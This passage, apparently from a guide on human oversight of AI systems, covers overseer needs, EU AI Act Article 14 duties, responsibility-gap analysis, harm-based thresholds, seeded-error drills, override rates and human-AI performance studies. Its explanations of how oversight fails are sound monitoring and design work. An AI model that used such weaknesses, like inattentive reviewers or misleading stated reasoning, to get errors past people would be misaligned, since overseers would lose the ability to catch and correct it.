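The two psychology groups wanted the AI to have a character. One designed a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance, and the other a penguin that danced or smiled when a good student answer appeared. Participants in three of the four groups wanted to treat the AI as a colleague they could discuss grades and share responsibility with.

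The researchers cite other studies to warn that a human-like AI could cause bias, overreliance or emotional attachment, but they did not test this themselves. The penguin, for example, could bias the overseer. If it dances because the AI has given an answer full points, the overseer sees the AI's verdict before judging the answer.

The request is still useful because it points to problems in the job. Participants wanted company and a way to question the AI's grades. Regular meetings with other graders could provide company, and a clear view of the AI's grading policy could help participants question its grades, with less risk of bias.

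People also can't report effects they don't notice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that interfaces built around recommendations lowered people's decision thresholds even though their overall performance stayed the same. People with more task knowledge were better at telling cases apart, but their thresholds dropped too, so interviewing experts would probably not have revealed the shift. Similarly, the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based on their earlier user studies made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

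In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked doctors who treat severely injured children what they wanted from an AI, and then tested it. These doctors must quickly decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Nineteen doctors at one hospital answered a survey. Seventeen wanted the AI to recommend treatments, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive a treatment, and 15 wanted to see the patient data the AI used. Only 3 wanted information about how the model was developed, and 3 wanted information about its performance.

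The researchers interviewed nine emergency physicians and then designed two displays. Both summarised the patient's data and highlighted abnormal values, and one also gave recommendations at the end. In an online experiment, 35 clinicians judged 12 simulated cases under time pressure, with one of the displays or without AI. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI. The summary alone did not clearly improve them, but the difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

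This suggests that the most popular request was a good one, but the reason it helped is unclear. In 134 of the 408 decisions with that display, participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Final answers they chose before it appeared were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the display without recommendations. The two displays were identical until then, so the recommendations can't explain all the improvement.

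Some needs appeared only after people had used the system. Several participants who ignored the recommendations said they didn't trust a system that could be wrong and whose training nobody had explained. A surgical resident (a doctor in specialist training) wrote, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Participants also worried that overruling the AI could have legal consequences, as people had in the earlier interviews. This concern calls for a clear policy on liability, since a better display would not resolve it.

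However, the mix of people had changed as well as their experience. Seventeen of the 19 survey respondents worked in emergency medicine, while 20 of the 35 participants in the experiment worked in surgery, including 16 residents. The researchers had also sent the survey to residents, but none completed it, and no residents were interviewed. At this hospital, a surgical fellow or senior resident leads the team together with an emergency physician, so the early research largely missed one of the two team leaders.

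Interviewing people after they have done the job can reveal some of these needs. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), 20 primary-care doctors reviewed an AI's consultations, and researchers then interviewed seven who had completed several scenarios. Other needs take longer to emerge. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues had three months to notice what bothered them about their work.

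### Who is missing from the sample

Small samples can miss a need. If one overseer in ten has a particular need, there is a 28 per cent chance that nobody in a random group of 12 has it. With 25 people, the chance falls to 7 per cent. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians with 1 to 35 years of experience from municipal, private and volunteer services.

The twelve graders were a much narrower group. They were between 20 and 32 years old, came from two fields and had hardly any experience of grading with AI. The researchers recruited them through their own institutions. Several were students, but they took part as graders, and nobody in the workshops represented the students being graded.

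Experience also affects what people want. According to *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), junior clinicians used an AI assistant to structure their analysis, while senior ones spent extra time checking and criticising it. A hospital that asked only its senior doctors might get a tool that helps them criticise the AI but doesn't suit juniors, who use the AI to structure their reasoning.

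Even stakeholders who are consulted may not speak freely. A resident may not want to tell the head of department that nobody reads the software's warnings, so it makes sense to interview the two separately. The designer should also ask what would happen to someone who reported such a problem.

Inviting affected people to take part doesn't by itself give them influence. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes how expert institutions often define the problem, choose the measures of success and control later changes, while the public can only give feedback. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that late consultation often feels like a token gesture and leaves people little say in fundamental design decisions.

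In the hiring example, if the company asks applicants for their views after buying the software, it can probably change little more than the instructions. If it asks them earlier and agrees with them on which decisions they can influence, applicants might demand the right to re-record an answer when the audio is poor, or object to software scoring their speech at all.

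## Turning needs and legal duties into design criteria

Suppose the head-CT hospital has finished its interviews. A radiologist wants to know whether the software looked at the whole scan. An emergency clinician wants a phone call about every bleed, because nobody in a busy department keeps refreshing the worklist. A patient's daughter wants to be sure that a doctor looked too. The law adds duties. An engineer can't build from these needs and duties as they stand, and the hospital has no clear way to tell whether it has satisfied them. They first have to become design criteria, each with a measure, a threshold and conditions.

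### The five abilities in Article 14

In the European Union, the main legal duty comes from Article 14 of the AI Act. Providers, the companies that put a high-risk system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 of the EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers. Each leaves the hospital with questions:

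| Overseers must be able to | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Which limitations a radiologist must know, and what share of errors they must notice |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Whether they must also resist the bias, and how anyone could tell |
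| (c) Interpret the output correctly | How often and how fast, and what a correct reading of "40 per cent probability of haemorrhage" is |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How long this may take, and what happens when nobody can reverse the effects |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Which state is safe while scans keep arriving, and who may stop the software at night |

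The wording on automation bias is the weakest because it addresses only awareness. A radiologist could describe the bias in a training quiz and still accept a wrong "no bleed" result an hour later. Awareness is only a means of preventing such errors, so the hospital should measure how often its radiologists accept wrong results.

Some of the vagueness is sensible because Article 14 covers both hiring software and medical devices, and a hit rate that suits one could be wrong for the other. The article therefore requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". But this means providers largely decide how much understanding is enough, at least until a regulator or court disagrees.

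Article 14 sets one numerical requirement. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Even under this rule, two people with the same training may well both confirm the same wrong match.

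The duties also fall on two organisations, the provider of the system and the deployer, which uses it. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, a software vendor can mark scans that its program never analysed, but the hospital would have to employ a second radiologist at night. If a criterion depends on both organisations, each needs someone responsible for its part.

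### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* page places recruitment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so the duties apply to the head-CT software from August 2028.

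If a vendor first sells a model of its software before the deadline, the high-risk rules don't apply to that model until its design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore install a new copy in 2029 without the protection of Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hospital that buys software now should write its oversight criteria into the contract instead of relying on the Act.

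One reason the European Union gave for the delay was that the harmonised standards, which set out in detail how to meet the legal requirements, were late. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard and then has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards.

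The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. DIN's published contents list includes several topics that Article 14 leaves open, such as the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias and the transition to a safe state. It also has a heading for cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time.

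Even the finished standard is unlikely to give the hospital its thresholds. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from BSI, the British standards body, describes the document as aimed mainly at providers and not specific to any sector. A standard for every sector can require a provider to work out the reaction time, but it can hardly set how many minutes a patient with a bleed may wait.

Other guidance is provisional too. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave compliance with the requirements to later guidelines. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers its *human oversight guideline* (2025) as practical advice until the standards are ready. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* page dates the draft international standard ISO/IEC 42105 to November 2025.

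### From values to requirements

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes how to turn a broad aim into something an engineer can build. His values hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what designers should achieve or avoid for the sake of a value. One of his examples is housing for hens, where animal welfare is the value, enough living space is a norm, and a minimum floor area per hen is a design requirement.

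The earlier example of the unanalysed scans fits into the hierarchy like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Patient safety |
| Norm | No patient with a bleed should wait dangerously long because the software missed it |
| Requirement | The worklist marks every scan that the software has not fully analysed |
| Design criterion | Radiologists identify at least 95 per cent of these scans within one minute of opening the worklist, at normal caseload |

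Van de Poel's lowest level covers the last two rows. Designers move down the hierarchy by specifying where a norm applies, what its goal is and how to achieve it. They check the result by moving up and asking what each requirement is for.

The upward check exposes requirements that look useful but do little. Suppose the compliance officer wants radiologists to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this scan". The box is meant to promote careful review but, like a routine signature, it shows only that someone was present.

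Moving down the hierarchy from a value to a norm requires judgement, because a value doesn't imply any particular norm. Two doctors who both care about patient safety may disagree about whether the software should lead to no more missed bleeds than before or to as few as possible. The second norm might justify doubling the night shift's staff. People can't settle this argument with the hierarchy alone, but they can use it to see what they are arguing about, which helps when the dispute seems to be about a number on a form.

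A hierarchy like this also doesn't show whether anyone is in a position to meet the requirements.

### Looking for responsibility gaps

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, begin with the people. They look for responsibility gaps, situations in which nobody has both the knowledge and the control needed to answer for an outcome, and derive oversight requirements from them. They designed the method for software that contains generative AI. It has four steps:

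1. Describe the system by how often people can intervene (control, C) and how much of its reasoning they can see (transparency, T).
2. Describe each human role by its authority (A), which is operational, supervisory or audit, and by its interaction with the system (I), which is active control, validation, monitoring or correction.
3. Pair the system with each role and look for a responsibility gap.
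4. Turn each gap into requirements, using an established technique such as goal analysis.

In their notation, the system pattern is P = C × T × S and a role is R = A × I × H. S and H stand for anything else that matters, such as the sensitivity of the data or the reviewer's workload. The gaps are G = P × R. The multiplication signs mean combinations, so one system pattern and two roles give two pairs to examine.

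Control and transparency can each be high or low, which makes four system patterns. Mao and colleagues combine these with five common roles: operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor. They name a typical gap for each of the 20 pairs. These are the gaps for reviewers, who approve individual outputs, and coordinators, who oversee the whole process:

| System pattern | Control | Transparency | Typical gap for a reviewer | Typical gap for a coordinator |
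|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-generation | High | High | Checks overlap, and it is unclear who is accountable for what | The line between operating and supervising is undefined |
| Blind steering | High | Low | Must approve results without enough information | Cannot see the model's behaviour well enough to assign responsibility |
| Review and approve | Low | High | Relies on partial or unreliable evidence from the model | Several layers of supervision, and confusion about who must respond |
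| Autonomous generation | Low | Low | Approves results without authority to change them | Several people share responsibility, and nobody clearly takes it |

### A contract-review assistant

Mao and colleagues work through the example of a law firm that uses an AI assistant to review draft contracts. The assistant examines each clause, flags risks and suggests revisions. People can rarely steer it while it works or see how it reached a suggestion, so control and transparency are low, which fits the autonomous generation pattern. The analysts add high sensitivity as an extra factor because a small mistake in a contract can have serious legal and financial consequences.

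A paralegal approves or modifies each suggestion. This role combines supervisory authority with validation, so the paralegal is a reviewer. A senior lawyer supervises the process but rarely changes a suggestion, which makes the lawyer a coordinator.

Pairing the system with the paralegal reveals an accountability gap, because the paralegal must approve revisions without being able to trace the evidence behind them. Pairing it with the senior lawyer reveals an ownership gap. The lawyer is supposed to supervise the system but sees its work only indirectly, and responsibility for its behaviour is so widely shared that perhaps nobody claims it.

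Mao and colleagues then set a main goal, that people review and approve the AI's revisions on the basis of transparent and traceable evidence. They divide it into smaller goals, assign each to the paralegal or the assistant, and ask what could prevent them from achieving it. This produces four requirements:

- The assistant displays its sources, confidence indicators and a short summary of its reasoning for each revision.
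- The paralegal verifies that adequate evidence supports each change before approving it.
- The assistant keeps detailed logs of its reasoning steps and sources.
- The senior lawyer audits these logs periodically.

This gives each requirement a reason and a person responsible for it. If the firm later lets the assistant handle simple contracts without a paralegal, it can see which requirements depended on the paralegal.

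The example also shows why an analyst shouldn't simply copy gaps from the table. The entry for a reviewer of an autonomous system describes someone with no authority to change the results, but this paralegal can modify every suggestion. The paralegal lacks evidence, which is closer to the entry for blind steering. An analyst who copied the reviewer entry might give the paralegal more authority, which wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

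The four requirements don't fully close the ownership gap either. The senior lawyer now has logs to audit, but no requirement specifies who is responsible for a harmful clause or who may suspend the assistant. A model's stated reasoning can be misleading, so a link to the relevant statute or precedent would be more useful than a log of reasoning steps.

Meeting the requirements also changes the system. Once the assistant displays its sources, transparency is arguably high, and the pattern becomes review and approve. The paralegal's new gap in the table is reliance on partial or unreliable evidence from the model. The firm should therefore repeat the analysis after each redesign. Because all 20 cells have a gap, no redesign will remove every gap, and someone has to judge when the remaining ones are small enough.

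### Does the method produce better requirements?

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, including 17 computer science students and three software engineers. Each participant wrote requirements for two imaginary hospital systems. One helped doctors draw up treatment plans during a consultation, and the other automatically sent patients follow-up messages after they went home. Participants used ordinary goal analysis for one system and added the gap analysis for the other.

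Two experts then rated the requirements from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the documents separately before agreeing on final scores:

| Quality | Goal analysis alone | With gap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Traceability of the reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Traceability of links in the document | 3.67 | 4.46 |
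| Conformance to the expected format | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The completeness score is the most informative, because a method for finding gaps should help people find needs they would otherwise miss. That score hardly changed. The gap analysis seems to have helped participants organise their requirements more than it helped them discover new ones. Help with organising is still useful in a project where dozens of people edit the same document.

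Participants liked the method more than the experts' scores would suggest. Their average agreement that it was more effective overall was 4.33 out of 5. However, every question asked whether the new method was better than the old one, which may have encouraged agreement. Participants also used ordinary goal analysis first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The added analysis took only about a minute and a half longer on average, although one participant called the learning curve "challenging".

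Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was mostly students and that nobody has tried the method in a real industrial project. They also note that organisations can blame a human reviewer for an AI's errors despite transparent documentation. A table that names the paralegal as accountable could even make it easier to shift blame if the firm skips the requirements that would give the paralegal evidence and time.

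The researchers took their measures of quality from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, under which requirements should also be verifiable. Nobody rated the documents on verifiability, and the requirements in the contract example would probably have scored badly. They include terms such as "adequate" evidence and "periodic" audits, so two inspectors could disagree about whether the same firm complies.

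### Criteria for the head-CT hospital

The head-CT software has two patterns, not the single one that Mao and colleagues expect of a system. When it flags a bleed, it highlights the region, so the radiologist can review and approve. A cleared scan has nothing to highlight, and the pattern is closer to autonomous generation. All the missed bleeds are among the cleared scans, so an analysis based on flagged scans would leave out the worst gap. There is also an ownership gap, because the safety team, the vendor and the head of department could each wait for another to act on a run of missed bleeds.

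The hospital could turn these findings into the criteria below. The thresholds are only examples. Seeded errors are known faults that testers place among ordinary cases.

| Desideratum | Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Test condition | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radiologists catch bleeds on scans that the software has cleared | Hit rate on seeded missed bleeds, and false-alarm rate on sound results | At least 95% and at most 5% | End of a night shift at normal caseload, with some scans taken after surgery | Head of radiology |
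| Understanding | Radiologists can tell whether the software analysed the whole scan and whether a known weakness applies | Share of scans for which they answer both questions correctly | At least 95% within one minute | After standard training, with some failed transfers and incomplete scans | Vendor's product manager |
| Intervention | Any radiologist on duty can suspend the software's ranking without losing track of waiting scans | Share of attempts after which every scan is visible and staff know that the ranking is off | All 30 attempts | At night, with the head of department absent and the network slow | Clinical safety officer |
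| Timing | Radiologists report a missed bleed in time for treatment | Time from the end of the scan to the call to the neurosurgeon | Within 25 minutes for at least 97% of the missed bleeds they catch | The busiest hour, with one radiologist on a break | Hospital operations manager |

The criteria should specify realistic test conditions because performance can depend heavily on them. A radiologist who catches 95 per cent of the bleeds the AI missed in a quiet room at ten in the morning may catch far fewer at five in the morning, after a night of scans. The conditions should also include the usual workload, so that a hospital can't pass by temporarily doubling its staff.

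The responsible person is whoever can change the thing that is failing. If reports come too late because a single radiologist covers the night, the operations manager, not the radiologist, can fix the rota. The manager should have to explain the result if the rota stays the same.

The hospital should also record where each criterion came from. The criterion on understanding came from the radiologist's question about whether the software analyzed the whole scan, and it covers part of the duties in Article 14(4)(a) and (c). If a vendor later proposes to remove the mark for incomplete scans, the hospital can look up who needs it.

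### How thresholds follow from tolerable harm

To justify a threshold such as 95 per cent, the hospital has to work backwards from the harm it can tolerate, because a threshold can look rigorous even if someone chose it for sounding strict.

Let M be the number of bleeds the software misses in a year, H the radiologists' hit rate for these bleeds, and t the share of caught bleeds that they report in time. Let s be the share of patients who suffer serious harm if their bleed is caught late or not at all, and L the number of seriously harmed patients the hospital is prepared to tolerate per year. The thresholds must then satisfy

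M × (1 − H × t) × s ≤ L

Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 scans a year and the software gets 200 wrong, including 60 missed bleeds. If a fifth of the patients whose bleeds are caught late or not at all suffer serious harm, and the hospital allows at most one such harm a year, H × t must be at least 0.917. The thresholds in the table give 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92, which just meets this requirement. A hit rate of 92 per cent would be enough only if every report arrived in time.

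If radiologists had a hit rate of 80 per cent, about 2.7 patients a year would be seriously harmed, far above the limit. Training and better displays might help. If they don't help enough, the software would have to miss no more than 22 bleeds a year instead of 60. The hospital might achieve this by, for example, no longer using the software on patients who have had surgery. The calculation also shows when the hospital is relying on its overseers to make up for software that isn't good enough.

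The other figures in the table need similar reasons. If a patient should reach the operating theatre within 90 minutes of the scan, and transport and preparation take 65, the radiologist has 25 minutes left. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce 490 unnecessary second looks a year. At ten minutes each, they would take about 82 hours, which a hospital can probably spare.

An average can hide a group of patients who fare worse. In an earlier example, just over half of the software's errors were on scans taken after surgery. If radiologists caught 92 per cent of the missed bleeds in patients scanned after surgery and 99 per cent in everyone else, they would still catch 95 per cent overall. The hospital could prevent this by applying the threshold to each group separately.

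The limit L remains a moral choice. One defensible starting point is that patients should be no worse off than before the hospital introduced the software. Applying this standard requires a record of how many bleeds doctors missed before then. A hospital without this record may want to collect one before it switches the software on, because it can't do so afterwards.

### When criteria conflict

A hospital can also find that meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet. Early warnings are an example, because they rest on less evidence. Suppose radiologists normally correct one missed bleed a week, and the safety team wants to know if the rate doubles. If missed bleeds occur at random, two possible rules for an alert compare as follows:

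| Rule | Chance of an alert in the first period after the rate doubles | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after a week with two or more missed bleeds | 59% | About 14 |
| Alert after four weeks with eight or more missed bleeds | 55% | Fewer than 1 |

The weekly rule can warn the team three weeks sooner, but the team would investigate a false alarm almost every month. After a year, it might ignore a real one. The hospital could use the weekly rule to trigger a quick look at the scans and the four-week rule to convene the safety board. A false alarm from the weekly rule would then take minutes to check and wouldn't require a board meeting.

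Fuller explanations take longer to read, which can make time limits harder to meet. Suppose 24 scans arrive each hour and a radiologist spends two minutes on each, so the average wait is 8 minutes by the queueing formula used earlier. Adding an explanation that takes 15 seconds to read to every scan raises the share of time the radiologist is busy from 80 to 90 per cent, and the average wait rises to about 20 minutes. Some patients would then wait well over the 25 minutes allowed. If the explanation appears only on the 10 per cent of scans where the software has a known weakness, the average wait is less than 9 minutes.

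Giving overseers more autonomy can blur their role. Radiologists may reasonably want to choose which cleared scans to examine closely and to set their own alert levels. If each does so, the safety team can't tell whether alerts dropped because the software improved or because a colleague set it to alert less often. In Mao and colleagues' terms, a radiologist who spends much of the shift adjusting the ranking becomes an operator as well as a reviewer, and has to judge the results of their own settings.

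The hospital can limit this conflict by separating how people work from what they must cover. Radiologists could keep the kinds of freedom that make the job bearable, such as choosing the order of their cases, when to take breaks and which comparison images to open. The department would decide which scans need a full check and who may change an alert level.

### Fixed minimums and weighted scores

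Some conflicts remain after redesign, and the hospital must then decide how much of one property to give up for another. A common approach is to score each design on every criterion, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025) proposes a related approach, multi-criteria decision analysis, to balance automation against human oversight. The proposal is research in progress and still needs a field trial.

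Weighted scores work well when a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. For example, a slightly slower display may be acceptable if it costs much less. But weighted scores don't suit detection, understanding, intervention and timing, because these depend on one another and an overseer who fails at any of them doesn't prevent the harm.

Suppose Design A has an excellent display, but so few radiologists work at night that most of their corrections come too late. Design B is mediocre throughout. Each figure below is the percentage of cases in which the overseer completes a step after completing the ones before it:

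| Design | Notices | Understands | Intervenes | In time | Average score | Errors corrected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 10 | 74 | 9% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 24% |

Design A has the higher average, but Design B corrects nearly three times as many errors. The last column is the product of the four percentages, so one very low figure makes it low, whereas the average can stay high. Changing the weights in the average would identify the better design only by luck. Design A scores higher if timing counts for 25 per cent of the total, but Design B does if it counts for 30 per cent. A committee could pick either weight without realising that this decides which design scores higher.

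Fixed minimums would rule out Design A, because no score for its display could make up for a failure in timing. But a minimum of 95 per cent would also rule out a design that reaches 94.9 per cent, though patients would never notice the difference. Designers would have little reason to improve anything that already passes. Small losses also accumulate, so a design that just meets a minimum of 90 per cent at each of the four steps corrects only 66 per cent of errors in time.

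The most important minimum should therefore apply to the whole process, from the AI's error to a correction that arrives in time. For the hospital, that minimum is the 92 per cent that follows from its limit on serious harm. Minimums for the separate steps are still useful because they show where a failing design goes wrong. Weighted scores for matters such as cost, comfort and the number of interruptions can then help the hospital choose between designs that pass.

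Sometimes no design will pass. Designs A and B both fall well short of the 92 per cent threshold, and the hospital shouldn't lower it just so that one of them passes. The hospital could hire more radiologists for the night shift and test Design A again. But even if all corrections then came in time, Design A would correct only 86 per cent of errors, so the hospital would also need better software or a narrower use for it.

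## Testing whether the oversight works

Once a hospital has set its criteria, it has to test whether its overseers meet them. The test has to compare the AI alone, the person alone, and the two together on similar cases, at the realistic workload the criteria specify. Without this comparison, the hospital can't tell whether good results come from the overseers or from the software.

Leaving out one of these comparisons can reverse the conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with an AI's advice, so the AI seems to have helped. But the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so giving people the final say made the results worse than the AI's own.

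In the same experiment, people also classified pictures of birds, with an equally accurate AI and the same interface. People alone classified 81 per cent correctly, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The AI was wrong on 27 of every 100 pictures, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors to reach 90 per cent.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure when some errors matter more than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, if every flag changed the result, the radiologist would leave 53 results wrong (49 false alarms and 4 misses) instead of 20. Accuracy would fall from 98 to 94.7 per cent, yet patients could be better off, because a missed bleed can do far more harm than a false alarm. A test should therefore count misses and false alarms separately and weigh them by the harm they cause.

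### Seeded errors and drills

Real errors are rare, and a hospital may not hear about a missed bleed for weeks. Seeding errors lets the hospital test oversight without waiting for real ones. It could take old scans on which the software missed a bleed, assign them to fictitious patients and add them to the worklist during a normal shift. No patient depends on these reports, but reading them takes time away from patients who are waiting.

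The seeded errors should be ones the software really makes, because overseers may catch invented errors more easily. The fictitious patients also need earlier scans and notes, or radiologists will recognize the test from the empty records. Radiologists should know that such tests take place, but not when.

The hospital could seed 59 of these errors and require radiologists to catch all of them. Passing would show with 95 per cent confidence that the radiologists catch at least 95 per cent of these errors. But radiologists who catch 99 per cent would fail this test about 45 per cent of the time. If the hospital instead seeded 181 errors and allowed up to four misses, a pass would give the same confidence, and radiologists who catch 99 per cent would pass about 96 per cent of the time.

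A larger test takes longer or distorts what it measures. At 10,000 scans a year, with one seeded error per 100 scans, it would take almost two years to seed 181 errors. Seeding five per 100 would take less than five months, but missed bleeds would then appear more than nine times as often as they normally do. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the test would overestimate how well the radiologists usually perform.

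Drills test whether people can intervene. For example, testers could freeze a copy of the worklist at four in the morning and see whether the radiologist on duty suspends the ranking and still finds every waiting scan. An announced drill shows whether staff can carry out the procedure, while an unannounced one also shows whether they notice that they need it. Even thirty successes out of thirty, the threshold suggested earlier for the head-CT hospital, would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent.

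### Comparing interfaces and following up after launch

To compare two interfaces, testers should assign participants to one at random, or have everyone use both, with half starting on each. Otherwise testers can mistake the effect of practice for an improvement in design. The test also needs enough errors to reveal a difference. If one interface raises the share of errors that participants catch from 80 to 90 per cent, testers need about 200 seeded errors per interface for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming that each judgement is independent. The trial of live web pages described earlier had only 28 wrong answers per interface.

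Langer and colleagues' working group on evaluation recommends combining such comparisons with qualitative methods. A hit rate can show that one display is worse, but interviewing the radiologists may reveal that they closed it because it covered the scan. The group also suggests measuring the overseers' mental workload, the time they take to resolve a problem, and the AI's performance with and without oversight.

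After launch, a hospital can make that last comparison without switching the oversight off. It needs to record the AI's original output, the radiologist's decision and, once known, the correct diagnosis. Checking the AI's output against the diagnosis shows how the AI would have done alone, and checking the radiologist's decision the same way shows how the two did together. To learn how radiologists do alone, the hospital can have them judge a random sample of scans before they see the AI's result.

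When the hospital compiles the correct diagnoses, it should include those from follow-up calls to patients it sent home. Otherwise, it will overestimate the accuracy of both the software and the radiologists.

### What a low override rate means

Override rates are cheap to collect, which makes them a tempting measure of oversight. But a low rate can mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking it. The three overseers in this illustration each override 1 per cent of outputs:

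| Per 1,000 outputs | Good AI, attentive overseer | Poor AI, inattentive overseer | Good AI, overseer meeting a quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Sound outputs overridden | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI errors that get through | 1 | 95 | 10 |

An independent check of 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs would usually distinguish the first two overseers. It would find at least one error about 5 per cent of the time with the first and more than 99 per cent of the time with the second. A reviewer could identify the third by examining the overrides, all of which replaced a correct output.

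A falling override rate probably means the AI has improved if overseers still catch as many seeded errors as before. If they catch fewer, they may be paying less attention.

### How well people and AI perform together

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

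The overall loss may have depended on the older experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and read new experiments involving generative AI. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The other results, more than nine in ten, cannot be used to tell whether the person added anything to the AI.

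The confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't establish that combinations have become worse. The experiments also differ greatly, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

These averages are only indirect evidence about oversight. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That role is closer to a radiologist's when diagnosing with AI than to a safety officer's when watching for faults. The experiments also measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and quality, which can get worse even as serious harm declines.

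Still, the pattern is discouraging for anyone who oversees an AI that is better at the task than they are, because they have few errors to correct and many correct decisions they could wrongly overrule. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time and the overseer catches 80 per cent of its errors, accuracy improves only if the overseer wrongly overrules less than about 1.6 per cent of its correct decisions. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a similar "dominance trap" in an analysis of seven clinical datasets. It concludes that people and AI do better together when they can correct each other's errors and tend not to make the same ones.

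### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic AI that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either AI, and followed 55 per cent of the recommendations, according to a conference abstract on the study.

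A high rejection rate does not show that overseers are vigilant. These professionals rejected 45 per cent of the AI's recommendations, but they did not single out the discriminatory AI, so their rejections offered little protection against it.

Participants could have resisted some discriminatory advice even if they followed both AIs about equally often overall. Suppose the two AIs gave different advice in only a tenth of cases, and participants followed the discriminatory advice in 35 per cent of those cases but followed all other advice 55 per cent of the time. The overall rate would drop only from 55 to 53 per cent. However, participants' decisions also depended on which AI advised them. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of participants' own prejudices. The Policy Lab concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent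 discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

An employer should therefore test the AI for discrimination before relying on anyone to catch it. The employer should also compare final decisions across groups, because overseers can introduce their own biases even when the AI is fair.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Green argues that these policies ask people to do a job they mostly cannot do. Green and other critics rely on evidence, summarised by Sterz and colleagues, that people accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and that remedies such as training have inconsistent effects. The critics also find it ironic that organisations often adopt an AI because it should decide better than their staff,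 then ask those staff to catch its mistakes.

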